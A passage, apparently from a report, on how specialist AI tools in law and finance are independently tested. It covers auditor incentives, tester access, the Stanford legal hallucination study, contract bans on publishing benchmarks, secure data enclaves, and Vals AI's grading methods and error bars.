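Percipient has a similar conflict on a smaller scale, because it helps developers improve the kind of model it grades. Vals AI is between a pure tester and a data seller. It licenses questions for validation, and a developer could learn a lot from them, but it does not offer Scale AI's range of data services. Sacra sees neutrality as Vals AI's main advantage over Scale AI, which gives Vals AI a commercial reason not to start selling training data. That reason would weaken if growth slowed. Investors who bought in at a $400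 million valuation and hope to triple their money need the company to be worth $1.2 billion. At ten times revenue, that means sales of $120 million a year, and the laboratories are among the customers most able to spend on that scale.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how payment affects testers comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution for the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was typically higher (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

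The economists ran a two-year field experiment. One group of plants carried on as before. In the other group, auditors were assigned at random and paid from a central pool instead of by the plants, and other people repeated some of their measurements. Auditors on the new terms were much less likely to report a polluting plant as compliant. The plants in that group also reduced their pollution, apparently because they could no longer count on a clean report.

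The old arrangement failed even though the auditors were separate companies. A plant that disliked an honest reading could hire another auditor the next year, and auditors knew it. AI developers have the same freedom to choose their testers, and their test scores could show a pattern similar to the bunching of plants' readings just under the limit. If a certifier's pass mark were 90% and a suspicious number of products scored 90% or 91%, with almost none at 88% or 89%, a buyer should ask how the certifier marked the tests.

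Repeating part of an AI test would take fairly little extra work. Suppose a tester spends 250 hours marking 3,000 summaries and deliberately ignores 10 severe errors to help a client. A second team then spends 25 hours re-marking 300 of the summaries, chosen at random. Each ignored error has a 90% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all 10 are left out is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The second team would therefore come across at least one of them about 65% of the time. Re-marking 600 summaries would raise the figure to about 89%. A tester that expected to be in business for years would be taking a serious risk by hiding errors.

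Parts of the Gujarat experiment do not carry over to AI. The state's regulator required the audits and could punish a plant that exceeded the legal limit, whereas an AI developer that dislikes its randomly assigned tester can usually decline to be tested. The auditors also measured physical quantities, which a second team with the right equipment could measure again. Legal work is harder to re-mark because the second team has to separate bias from ordinary disagreement between lawyers. They also need the same version of the product, which the developer may have replaced by then.

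The plants in the treatment group also got the main changes together, so comparing the two groups cannot show how much of the effect came from random assignment, the pool or the back-checks. This is a problem for anyone who wants to copy only the cheapest part. For instance, a central fund that still let developers pick their tester would leave in place the threat that made Gujarat's auditors compliant.

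### The case for letting the developer pay

There is a case for having developers pay for tests, despite the evidence from Gujarat. The economists Stahl and Strausz (2017) argue in *Certification and Market Transparency* that the market learns more when the seller pays for certification than when the buyer does. They reason that a seller uses certification to prove that its product is good, while a buyer uses it to check whether the seller is lying.

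Suppose a good contract-review tool is worth $100,000 a year to a law firm, a poor one is worth $40,000, and a reliable test costs $10,000. A certified tool sells for $80,000. If developers pay for the test, those with good tools will have them tested, because an untested tool would sell for $40,000 at most. Those with poor tools won't, because their tools would fail. Law firms can then infer that an untested tool is poor, because a developer with a good one would have had it certified.

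Now suppose the law firm has to pay for the test, and a developer without a certificate asks for $80,000. If the tool is poor, a test saves the firm from overpaying by $40,000. The test costs $10,000, so it is worth buying only if there is at least a one in four chance that the tool is poor. When fewer than a quarter of the tools at that price are poor, firms skip the test and some overpay. If every firm tested, developers of poor tools would stop asking for $80,000, and firms would then have no reason to keep testing. The market therefore settles where only some firms test and some poor tools still sell at the price of good ones.

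The argument is stronger because firms pay for the same work repeatedly. In this example, each law firm buys its own test of the same tool, while a developer would pay for one test that serves all the firms.

The argument works only if buyers treat the lack of a certificate as a bad sign. They can't do that yet in legal AI, where so few products have been through an outside test that being untested is normal. Alexi tried to change this in its announcement by pointing out that many well-known legal technology companies had chosen not to take part. The remark was self-serving, but if buyers started to see not taking part as a bad sign, those companies would have a reason to enter the next study.

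The tester also has to report honestly, which the auditors in Gujarat often did not. Economists have studied certifiers that take bribes as a separate problem, but a certificate can lose its value without a bribe. If a tester passes poor tools to win repeat business, good and poor tools look the same again, and the developer of a good one has wasted its $10,000.

The two pieces of research are compatible. The case for making sellers pay depends on who decides to have a product tested and bears the cost, while the trouble in Gujarat came from plants choosing and directly paying the person who measured them. A scheme could let any developer apply for a test and charge a fixed fee in advance, whatever the result. It would then pick the tester at random, pay it from the pooled fees and have a second team recheck a sample of its work. Developers with good products would still have a reason to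 apply, but testers would have no reason to please them.

Such a lottery would need several competent testers to choose from, and legal AI barely has that many. It would also need someone to run the pool. Developers are unlikely to set up a system that takes away their choice of tester, so a regulator, or a group of buyers too large for developers to ignore, would probably have to push for it.

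## Getting access to the product and to realistic data

Even a well-funded, independent tester with good questions may be unable to get the product, because developers of specialist software often sell only to approved customers. The records that would make the most realistic test are also confidential.

### What each level of access allows

| Access | What the tester can do | A claim it could help to test |
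|---|---|---|
| Public demonstration | Watch the product handle cases that the developer picked | Only that the product can do the task at least once |
| Ordinary paid account | Put its own questions to the product by hand, as a customer would | "Answers nine in ten questions on US case law correctly" |
| Programming interface (API), through which other software can send questions | Run thousands of cases, and repeat them to see whether the answers change | "Makes fewer than 1 severe error in 1,000 summaries" |
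| Configured product inside the buyer's systems | Test with the buyer's own settings, templates and records | "Drafts accurate summaries at this hospital" |
| Logs and version history | See what customers ask, what the software retrieved and when the developer changed it | "90% accurate on the questions our customers ask" |
| Model internals | Examine the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its intermediate calculations | "Makes no use of a patient's insurance status" |

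A test is black-box if the tester sees only inputs and outputs, and white-box if the tester can also inspect the model's workings. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that rigorous audits need more than black-box access. One reason, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), is that testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so the result depends on how well they choose them.

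That matters most for dangerous capabilities, where one overlooked behaviour can outweigh thousands of good answers. A competence claim, though, is usually about how often a product does an ordinary job properly, and an assessor can measure that directly from a sample of its outputs. For example, a hospital can count the tumours a product misses without seeing the model's weights. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that black-box testing covers the system from end to end, and that an auditor can usually reuse the same test after the developer changes the model's architecture.

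Testers also need records of the training data. External validation requires cases that the developer did not use to build the product, and a tester can't reliably tell from a model's answers whether it has seen a case before. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls access to such records "outside-the-box" access and reports that it is still highly limited for the most advanced general models.

For most competence claims, the tester should ask for the configured product, its version history and a reliable account of its training data, and would seldom learn much more from the model's weights.

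### The Stanford study of legal research tools

In 2023 and 2024, the two companies that dominate American legal research were selling AI tools with strong claims about hallucination. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" from Lexis+ AI. A Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval-augmented generation, used in the company's Westlaw product AI-Assisted Research, "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". With this technique, the software searches a legal database and then gives the language model the question and the retrieved documents.

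*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested these claims with 202 questions. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exams, and 70 concerned recent changes in the law or differences between courts. Another 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers registered the questions publicly before the test, so they could not keep only those that made the products look bad. They pasted each question into the products' chat windows and graded the answers by hand. Another grader, working only from the written criteria, agreed with the original grades on 85.4% of a sample of 48 answers.

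The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or if it cited a source that did not support it. This definition covers more than invented cases. When they asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it offered a real case by a different judge. The citation was genuine and linked, so it was "hallucination-free" on LexisNexis's narrow wording, but a lawyer who relied on the answer would still have been embarrassed.

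#### The dispute over access

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, tested Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool that searches only the company's library of practice guides, and not Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Critics objected that this was the wrong product. One of them, Greg Lambert of the law firm Jackson Walker, asked the Westlaw tool why Justice Ginsburg had dissented in *Obergefell*, the same-sex marriage case. It correctly replied that she had not, whereas Ask Practical Law AI had accepted the false premise. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) pointed out that the "nearly zero" remark had also been about Westlaw.

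Magesh and colleagues said they had asked Thomson Reuters for access to the Westlaw tool three times and the company had refused. The two sides disagree about when it gave them access. The researchers write that this happened after they released their first results. In Thomson Reuters' *AI on Trial*, an executive says it happened in the days before publication, after the company saw an advance copy. Either way, access came too late for the first version, because the researchers had finished running their questions on 22 April. They tested the Westlaw tool in late May.

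| Product, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% |

Thomson Reuters was right that the first version had tested the wrong tool, since the Westlaw product gave about twice as many accurate answers. But it also hallucinated about twice as often. This may be partly because its answers were longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which left more room for error. The sample was also small, so its 33% hallucination rate could be off by about six points either way. Halving that margin would have taken about 800 questions, all of which had to be pasted in and then graded, which takes even more work.

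#### The company's reply

Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, replied in a post for Thomson Reuters that the tool was about 90% accurate in the company's own tests, which used hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior one settled any disagreement. Dahn suggested that the Stanford questions included types that customers rarely or never ask.

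Both figures could be right. If the tool were 42% accurate on hard questions and 95% accurate on the rest, and only one customer question in ten were hard, its overall accuracy would be about 90%. Magesh and colleagues accept that they did not measure the error rate in everyday use. They say that only the companies know what lawyers ask, so an outsider would need the logs to work out how accurate the tool is in practice.

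Even so, unusual questions don't explain the result very well. Across the products, accuracy was highest on the oddest questions in the set, those with a false premise, and lower on the categories closest to lawyers' real work. Dahn's post also did not include the company's questions or grades, so nobody outside the company could check the 90% figure.

#### Later tests

These rates are now out of date. LexisNexis released a new version of Lexis+ AI in late April 2024, as the first round of testing was ending, and both companies released newer products in 2025. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the study with caution for this reason.

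The closest later test is Vals AI's legal research study of October 2025, in which Alexi, ChatGPT and two other products all beat the lawyers who answered the same 200 questions. Alexi reports that it scored 80% on accuracy and the lawyers 71%. This suggests that legal research tools in general had become much more reliable, although the 80% can't be compared directly with Stanford's 65% because the two studies used different questions and grading.

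The Vals AI benchmark does not cover the products in the Stanford study. Neither Thomson Reuters nor LexisNexis opted in, and a third large company, vLex, withdrew before publication, according to a LawSites report quoted in Briefly's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*.

Vals AI tests legal products only with the developer's approval. This gets it the right product and help with setup, but it also left its study without the market leaders. LexisNexis says the Stanford team never contacted it, so that team did not depend on its consent. Because the team worked independently, however, it at first tested the wrong Thomson Reuters product. Developers can also attach conditions to their permission. In its statement on the Stanford study, Thomson Reuters said that benchmarks and definitions should be "established in partnership with those working in the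 industry".

### Why a model's score is not the product's

The Westlaw tool appears to have run on GPT-4, the OpenAI model that the researchers tested for comparison. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) notes that GPT-4 alone hallucinated on 43% of the questions, against 33% for the Westlaw tool. A law firm that relied only on the model's score would have overestimated the tool's hallucination rate by ten percentage points.

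It would also have learned little about how each product failed. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of the Westlaw tool's hallucinations but only 28% of those in Lexis+ AI. Poor retrieval was the most common cause in Lexis+ AI, contributing to 47% of hallucinations, compared with 20% for Westlaw. For example, when the researchers asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", a rule about mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a definition of "moral turpitude", a different concept. A better language model might fix many of the Westlaw errors, but it would not help much if the search keeps retrieving the wrong documents.

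The researchers could not fully trace the errors because the products listed the documents they had retrieved but not the passages they passed to the model. When an answer ignored the key passage, the researchers could not tell whether the model had misread it or never received it. With access to the developer's logs, they might have been able to tell.

A model's score is still useful for screening, because a product is unlikely to reason well if the model behind it reasons badly. But the product's developer chooses the search, the instructions and the filters, which are much of what the buyer pays for.

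### Contracts that restrict testing

A tester who pays for an account may still not be allowed to test the product with it. Magesh and colleagues note that LexisNexis's terms prohibited automated access. Other contracts stop customers from publishing what they find.

The ban on publishing comes from database software. In 1982 the computer scientist David DeWitt ran a benchmark in which Oracle's database performed poorly. This displeased Larry Ellison, Oracle's co-founder, and the company added a licence term that banned publishing such results without its approval. Other software companies copied the term, which became known as the DeWitt clause. *The DeWitt clause's censorship should be illegal* argues that many researchers now never start such work, because they know they could not publish it.

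Some AI companies have similar terms. A customer contract from xAI forbids using tools to "benchmark any Services". *Prohibition on Publishing Benchmarks*, an entry in ConductAtlas' database of companies' terms, lists a ban on publishing benchmarks of the video generator Luma AI as of July 2026. Amazon's terms for Bedrock, its service for running AI models, are milder. According to ConductAtlas, a customer who discloses a benchmark of Bedrock gives Amazon permission to test the customer's products and publish the results.

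It is hard to say how common such bans are. ConductAtlas puts the Luma clause in a category found on 281 of 352 platforms. But it counts 4,244 other provisions in that category, about a dozen per platform, so the category probably covers much more than bans on benchmarks.

These companies sell general models and computing services, so their terms are weak evidence about products for hospitals, law firms or banks. LexisNexis told LawSites that its own analysis had found a much lower rate of hallucination than Stanford's, but it did not claim that publishing Stanford's results broke its terms. A restriction could still apply to specialist buyers indirectly. xAI's contract requires customers to include an acceptable use policy in their agreements with their own users, and a developer building a medical tool on xAI's model might copy the ban on benchmarking into that policy.

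A ban on publishing test results would be expensive for buyers. If a test costs $50,000 and a hundred hospitals cannot share the results, they will have to spend $5 million in total to learn the same thing or, more likely, go without the information.

### Running a hidden model on hidden records

Realistic data is as hard to get as the product. A hospital cannot simply send patients' records to a developer, and the developer does not want to hand over a model that a competitor might copy. Law firms and banks have the same problem with client files and account data.

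One solution is to test the model on the records inside a computer that keeps each side's material from the other. BeeKeeperAI, which the Coalition for Health AI certified to provide such tests, offers a product called EscrowAI to do this. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* describes it as "a secure middleman". Its first planned use was testing models for chronic heart failure on records from Mount Sinai in New York and Morehouse School of Medicine in Atlanta.

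Secure environments differ in their details, but a typical one works like this:

1. The hospital selects the patients, removes their names and attaches the correct answer to each record, such as whether the patient had heart failure. It then encrypts the records with a key that only it holds.
2. The developer encrypts its model with a key of its own.
3. Both sides approve the program that will score the model, and agree which results may leave the environment.
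4. A computer loads the approved program into a protected part of its memory, which even the computer's operator cannot read. The processor produces a signed fingerprint of the program, a short code that would change if anyone altered a line.
5. Each side's system checks the fingerprint. If it matches the approved version, the system releases the key to the protected memory and nowhere else.
6. The model runs on the decrypted records, and the program compares its output with the correct answers. Only the agreed results come out, such as the share of heart failure cases the model found.

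At the end, the developer and the hospital have both seen the scores, but the developer hasn't seen any patient's record and the hospital hasn't seen the model. The operator has handled only encrypted files. All of them have to trust the maker of the processor. They also have to choose carefully which results to report, because the developer could work out something about a patient from a separate score for a group containing only that patient.

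If the developer also takes a fingerprint of the model file, a buyer can later check that the version on sale is the version that passed. The arrangement works only if the developer has the model to hand over. Many products send their questions to another company's model over the internet, which would take patients' records out of the protected memory and defeat its purpose.

Encryption can't correct errors in the answers that the hospital attached to the records. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have heart failure but the hospital recorded it for only 80. A perfect model flags all 100, and the scoring program counts 20 as false alarms. A worse model that had learned to copy the hospital's recording habits would flag only the 80 and get a perfect score. In an open test, the developer could ask a cardiologist to read the 20 disputed charts, but in a sealed test the hospital's own doctors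 would have to read them.

A secure environment also doesn't make the patients typical. The data for the heart failure tests come from two academic centres in large cities, although Fierce Healthcare calls them nationally representative. If a model found 90% of cases in city hospitals and 75% in rural ones, and rural patients made up 5% of the cases in the test, its overall score would be 89%. A rural hospital would reasonably expect a similar result. The partnership does not offer local validation, so the hospital would have to discover the lower rate itself.

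The sealed method also works better for products whose output a program can check. A program can compare a yes-or-no prediction with a recorded diagnosis without anyone reading the record, but it cannot reliably judge whether a summary left out an important allergy or a contract review missed a risky clause. An expert has to compare those outputs with the original file. If the file is confidential, the expert is usually an employee of the hospital or law firm, or an outsider it has authorised to see the file.

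## Building and grading the test when experts disagree

An expert who compares an AI summary with a confidential file still needs a standard for grading the summary. When the work has no agreed right answer, the tester has to write one, and the tester's choices in doing so can change a score by more than the difference between two products' scores. Vals AI's legal report of February 2025 is a good example because it describes those choices in some detail.

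### Choosing tasks and collecting cases

Vals AI asked law firms which tasks they wanted AI tools tested on. It left legal research for a separate study and tested seven other tasks: extracting data from documents, answering questions about a document, summarising, redlining, analysing court transcripts, building chronologies, and searching EDGAR, the US securities regulator's database of company filings. For each task, the firms supplied questions and documents, an ideal answer, a list of what a correct answer had to contain, and the seniority of the lawyer who would normally do the work.

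Client confidentiality stopped the firms from sharing their past work, which would have been the most realistic material, so their lawyers wrote new answers for the study. This kept the cases small, with each chronology in the test drawing on a single document, whereas a litigator's may draw on hundreds. Vals AI also considered a task on e-discovery (searching a large body of documents for evidence) but dropped it for lack of data.

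Scores also depend on how the tester uses a product. Harvey's redlining feature only reviewed documents that already contained tracked changes, so Vals AI tested Harvey's general assistant instead. Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel put the exact wording of a clause in its footnotes, but the test counted only the main answer. A firm that uses either product as its developer intended might get better results than the scores suggest.

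### Writing the reference answers

Vals AI split each ideal answer into "checks", which a response could pass or fail separately. One question asked whether a contract could be terminated for breach. The lawyers in the control group correctly said that it could, but left out that the party in breach sometimes had a period to fix the breach first. With separate checks, they could get credit for the first point but not the second. Separate checks also make disputes easier to settle, since two experts who can't agree whether an answer is "good" may still agree whether it mentions that period.

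| Task | Questions | Checks | Lawyers (%) | Best AI tool (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extraction | 30 | 204 | 71.1 ± 3.2 | Harvey, 75.1 ± 3.2 |
| Questions about a document | 30 | 77 | 70.1 ± 5.2 | Harvey, 94.8 ± 2.5 |
| Summaries | 20 | 197 | 50.3 ± 3.6 | CoCounsel, 77.2 ± 3.0 |
| Redlining | 20 | 69 | 79.7 ± 4.8 | Harvey, 65.0 ± 5.0 |
| Transcript analysis | 30 | 54 | 53.7 ± 6.8 | Harvey, 77.8 ± 5.7 |
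| Chronologies | 10 | 118 | 80.2 ± 3.6 | Harvey, 80.2 ± 3.6 |
| EDGAR research | 100 | 100, plus 123 for citations | 70.1 ± 3.0 | Oliver, 55.2 ± 3.3 |

The report gives Harvey's redlining score as 65.0% in its table but 59.4% in its text. The lower figure is probably right, because it equals 41 of the 69 checks, while no whole number of checks comes to 65.0%. If so, the lawyers' lead is about 20 points instead of 15.

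The oddest number in the table is the lawyers' 50.3% on summaries, which means the control group included only half of what lawyers at law firms had put in the reference summaries. Vals AI concluded that AI tools summarise documents well. But the result may also mean that competent lawyers disagree about what belongs in a summary, and Vals AI accepts that another firm might have judged the answers differently. A tester could find out by asking a second firm to summarise the same 20 documents and marking its work against the first firm's checks. If the second firm also scored around 50%, the checks would mostly reflect one firm's preferences.

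Testers can measure this kind of disagreement before testing any product. Two experts mark the same answers separately, and the tester counts how often their verdicts match. The raw count overstates their agreement, because two people who pass most things will often agree by chance. Suppose each expert passes 80% of checks. By chance alone, they would both pass 64% and both fail 4%, so they would agree 68% of the time. If they actually agree 86% of the time, they exceed chance by 18 points out of a possible 32, or about 56%. Statisticians call this figure Cohen's kappa. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

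If the experts still disagree after talking it over, the tester can accept either answer or drop the check. Dropping it makes the marking more consistent, but tends to remove from the test the parts of the job that take the most judgement. A test built only from checks everyone agreed on would give the buyer a precise score, but only for the easier parts of the work.

### What the lawyers were asked to do

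The lawyers in the control group did not know about the study, so they did not take the extra care people take when they know they are being tested. For the same reason, nobody told them they would lose marks for brevity. They averaged about 39 minutes per answer, against 6 minutes for the slowest AI tool, and tended to write the shortest answers. Vals AI found that longer answers scored better on some tasks, and suggested that the lawyers might have written more if they had known who would read the answer and what it was for.

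A checklist of required points also doesn't penalize a long answer for its errors. In one redlining question, a contract had a single new clause. The lawyers found it and described its effect briefly. Harvey's long answer included the clause too, but also wrongly flagged many other passages as changes. Both answers would pass if the grader checked only for a mention of the new clause. Harvey's answer is much worse for a law firm because someone has to work through the false alarms, so a tester should either deduct marks for them or report them separately.

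The comparison sometimes favoured the lawyers. For EDGAR research, they could use Google and the regulator's search page, while the AI tools had only the question and whatever filings they could access.

### Marking with a model judge

A language model judged each check. It received the reference answer, the one element to look for and guidance on how to assess it, and returned a pass or fail with an explanation. This saved Vals AI 400 hours of marking by hand, but the company says a model judge is not good enough to replace an expert.

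Vals AI then reviewed the failing marks a second time, which protects products from unfair failures but leaves unfair passes uncorrected. Suppose a judge passes 150 of 200 checks, and 8 of the passes and 8 of the fails are wrong. The true score is 75%, because the mistakes cancel out. If a reviewer corrects only the wrongful fails, the reported score rises to 79%.

A judge's mistakes can also favour one side. Suppose a lawyer and an AI tool each include 70% of the required points, and the judge correctly passes 97% of those. When a point is missing, the judge wrongly passes 10% of the lawyer's short answers, but 25% of the tool's long ones because they contain something that sounds similar. The lawyer then scores 70.9% and the tool 75.4%. The judge's mistakes account for this whole gap, which is about as large as the one between Harvey and the lawyers on data extraction. Nothing in the report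 suggests that this happened or rules it out.

Experts can check for such errors by re-marking a random sample of both passes and fails for each product, without seeing the judge's verdicts. A tenth of the marking in the Vals AI study would have taken about 40 hours, or $8,000 at $200 an hour. The tester can then correct the scores. If the judge passes 95% of the points that are present and 20% of those that are missing, the true score is (observed score − 0.20) ÷ 0.75. An observed 60% becomes 53% and an observed 90% becomes 93%, so the uncorrected scores understate the differences between products. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a method by Feng and colleagues for the related problem of certifying that a failure rate is below a set limit when the judge is imperfect.

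### How much a four-point lead is worth

Harvey scored 75.1 ± 3.2 on data extraction and the lawyers 71.1 ± 3.2. The number after the ± is the standard error, roughly how far a score would typically move if the tester drew a new set of similar questions. Vals AI took its formula from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). For pass-or-fail marks it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share passed and *n* is the number of marks. For the lawyers, *p* = 0.711 and *n* = 204, which gives the 3.2 points in the table. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score, so the lawyers' score could plausibly lie between 65% and 77%.

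The standard error of the gap between two independent scores is √(3.2² + 3.2²), or about 4.5 points, which is larger than the gap itself. If Harvey and the lawyers were equally good, a difference of four points or more would still occur more than a third of the time. On questions about documents, Harvey led by 24.7 points with a standard error of about 5.8, a lead very unlikely to be due to chance.

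Even these calculations are too optimistic, because the checks are not independent. The hardest extraction question required 40 pieces of information across three credit agreements. The lawyers' score on it, 39.2%, fits 47 out of 120, so this one question seems to have contained 120 of the task's 204 checks. A tool that can't read the layout of a credit agreement will fail dozens of those checks at once. Vals AI gave all 30 questions equal weight in the score, so this question counted for a thirtieth of it but supplied more than half of the *n* in the error formula.

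If *n* is 30 instead, the standard error rises to about 8 points for each score and 11 for the gap. These are upper estimates because the formula assumes all-or-nothing marks, and partial marks vary less. Miller gives a formula that groups related marks and accounts for how closely they vary together. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, it produced a standard error three times as large as the usual formula did. *A Calibrated Instrument* also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical standard errors for language model tests are 40% to 60% too small. Correcting for that would widen ±3.2 to between ±5.3 and ±8.

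Another adjustment would reduce the standard error instead. Harvey and the lawyers answered the same questions, so an unusually hard set would have lowered both scores and changed the gap less. Miller recommends taking the difference in scores on each question and calculating the standard error from those differences. If the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.5, an 11-point standard error would shrink to about 8 points, which is still twice Harvey's lead.

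The result for questions about documents holds up under the same analysis. The AI tools usually passed either all or none of the checks on a question, so it makes sense to treat the sample as 30 questions, not 77 checks. Harvey's lead then has a standard error of about 9 points and is still more than two and a half times that size. A law firm could reasonably act on that result, but it shouldn't choose a product for its lead on data extraction.

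Doing the calculation properly requires each participant's score on every question. A tester could publish those scores in a spreadsheet that identifies the questions only by number, and keep the questions themselves private. The work is modest. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, notes that every method in the software is decades old.

### The legal research study

For its October 2025 study, Vals AI had people grade the answers instead of an AI model, because a legal research question can have several acceptable answers. Six law firms contributed to a set of 200 questions. Vals AI dropped one question that named the wrong jurisdiction, although the lawyers and three of the four products had identified the mistake and answered under the right law.

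Markers gave up to three points for accuracy, three for the cited sources and two for style and format, which Vals AI then weighted 50-40-10. An accuracy score of 80% therefore means an average of 2.4 points out of 3, not that four answers in five were right. One product could reach that by getting 80% of answers fully right and the rest completely wrong, and another by getting 40% fully right and making small errors in the rest. A lawyer who checks everything might prefer the second product, but one who checks little would end up relying on errors from either.

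The four products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. If scores on individual questions typically varied by 30 points around the average, the standard error would be about 2 points for each overall score and about 3 points for the gap between any two. The ranking of the products would then be very weak evidence of which is better. The evidence that the lawyers did worse looks stronger, at least in comparison with the best product.

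The size of the products' lead over the lawyers on individual questions is less clear. Vals AI reports that the products' average score beat the lawyers' on 150 questions. It gives an average margin of 31 points where AI did better and 9 where the lawyers did. Those figures would put the products about 21 points ahead overall, but LegalTech Monitor gives the actual average lead as seven, so the margins must measure something narrower than they appear to.

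The marking was still noisy when people did it. When ChatGPT declined to answer a question about campaign contribution limits and suggested some websites, the markers gave it half a point on average, "for unknown reasons" according to Vals AI. Having at least two markers per answer helps, but the report does not include how often they agreed. Only scores of zero went to a third marker, so the extra check mainly protected participants from harsh marks, as in the first study.

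Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) objected that the lawyers had no strong incentive to keep researching and no supervising partner to send weak answers back. This is a good objection to the headline that AI beats lawyers, since a junior lawyer's research usually gets some review before it reaches a client. The objection matters less to a firm that wants to know whether a tool's first draft is better than a junior's. That firm would want to compare the two after review, which the study did not do.

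Two of the published examples suggest that the lawyers again lost points partly because their answers were short. In one, they were asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has power over nonprofits. Their short answer did not explain the exceptions and scored 18%, while every product scored at least 80%. In the other, a question about a "sponsor" and an "unlicensed broker" was really about selling securities. The lawyers understood this and scored 100%, while the products scored between 3% and 80%, and some answered as if the question were about real estate.

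Artificial Lawyer also pointed out that the test did not allow follow-up questions, which lawyers normally ask. Tara Waters, a consultant who worked on the study, replied that judging quality and users' experience at scale is a huge challenge. She added that the study had not tested research for court filings, where public chatbots have caused the most trouble. This is a serious gap, because Vals AI itself counted more than 370 cases worldwide in which AI-assisted court submissions contained invented citations or faulty legal analysis.

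The answers were also three months old by publication. In *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*, Legal IT Insider expected developers to complain about the delay. By November 2026, Vals AI (2026) listed legal tests including one on Canadian court cases and another called Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark. A test named after a developer may still be fair, but buyers should ask who wrote its reference answers before using it to compare Harvey with a rival.

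### Tests of financial work

Finance looks easier to mark than law because so many answers are numbers. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026) describes a test based on the work of a second- or third-year investment banking analyst. A model has two hours and six tools, including a calculator and a search of company filings, to answer a question about public companies. It might have to compare the inventory efficiency of Home Depot and Lowe's, or value a company from its expected future cash flows.

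Some of the checks are "dealbreakers", facts or numbers the answer must include. An answer that misses one scores zero, however good the rest is. This is closer to how a bank would treat the work, since a valuation with the wrong debt figure is useless even if it is well explained. A jury of three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic grades the answers. The models also grade their own developers' products, but no single company's model decides the result.

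In June 2026 Gemini 3.5 Flash led with 57.9%, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 56.3%. Every model answered fewer than 46% of the questions perfectly, and the best score on financial modelling and past deals was 23%. A month earlier, the top score on Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* (2026) was 64.4%. The new version has harder questions, stricter tolerances for numbers and the dealbreaker rule, so the lower score does not mean that models had become worse. The Decoder reported 48.3% for OpenAI's o3 on the original version, so a chart of the three leading scores would show a rise and a fall that partly reflect changes to the test.

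The top two models are less than two points apart, a gap that could also be due to chance. Vals AI's *Methodology* explains that the error bars for this test come from running each model three times. They show how much a model's answers vary on the same questions, but not how much the score depends on which questions Vals AI chose. With 450 questions, that choice could add a standard error of more than two points.

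Vals AI requires every question to have one clear answer, but its own example shows how hard that is to achieve. The question asks whether the health insurer Centene had to pay a rebate to policyholders in 2020 or 2025. The reference answer is no for both years. A model answered that Centene as a whole did not, but that some of its plans did, and cited a news report about $87.5 million in rebates to customers in Missouri. The answer failed both checks and scored 60%. If the news report is right, many analysts would prefer the model's answer to the reference.

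Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026) tests models on tasks that take an expert at least five hours, such as building a spreadsheet to value a takeover. Claude Fable 5.1 led in October 2026 with 76.7%, and three other models were within 1.5 points. For half of the score, the model fills in a template, and a program compares the cells with the correct version. For the other half, the model builds the spreadsheet from scratch, and a model judge gives partial credit.

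The marking method affects the ranking a great deal. Grok 4.6 came 31st overall, with 54.7% on the templates, but it scored 70.8% for building spreadsheets from scratch, slightly higher than Claude Opus 5.5, which came second overall. The two halves test different tasks, so this doesn't prove that the judge was too generous. But a bank should look at the half that resembles its own work, and at the scores for each type of check as well as the total. When Claude Fable 5.1 built spreadsheets from scratch, it passed 89% of the checks on formulas but only 64% of those on the numbers, because one wrong input produces wrong results in all the formulas that depend on it.

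Vals AI has since released version 1.1 with a new judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which was one of the ranked models. Changing the judge can change scores even if the products stay the same. A careful tester would mark some old answers with both judges and publish the difference.

The Excel test replaced an older one, CorpFin, in May 2026. Li and colleagues write that CorpFin no longer separated the models well enough, although Vals AI kept posting results for it until August. Vals AI's *CorpFin* (2026) describes questions about credit agreements, which are contracts for large corporate loans, often over 200 pages long. Vals AI calls the test "saturated", though the top score was 73.2%, for Claude Opus 5, and the term usually means that models get nearly everything right. The next two models were within two points of the top score.

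Models may have stalled there because the remaining questions are very hard, or because some of the reference answers are disputable. CorpFin includes questions of judgement on which two bankers could easily disagree, such as whether an agreement defines a company's earnings in an unusual way. If experts would reject a quarter of the reference answers, a model that answered every question correctly would also score about 75%. A human baseline would help distinguish these explanations. Meanwhile, a bank should not take "saturated" to mean that AI can now read credit agreements reliably.

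### What private test sets cost

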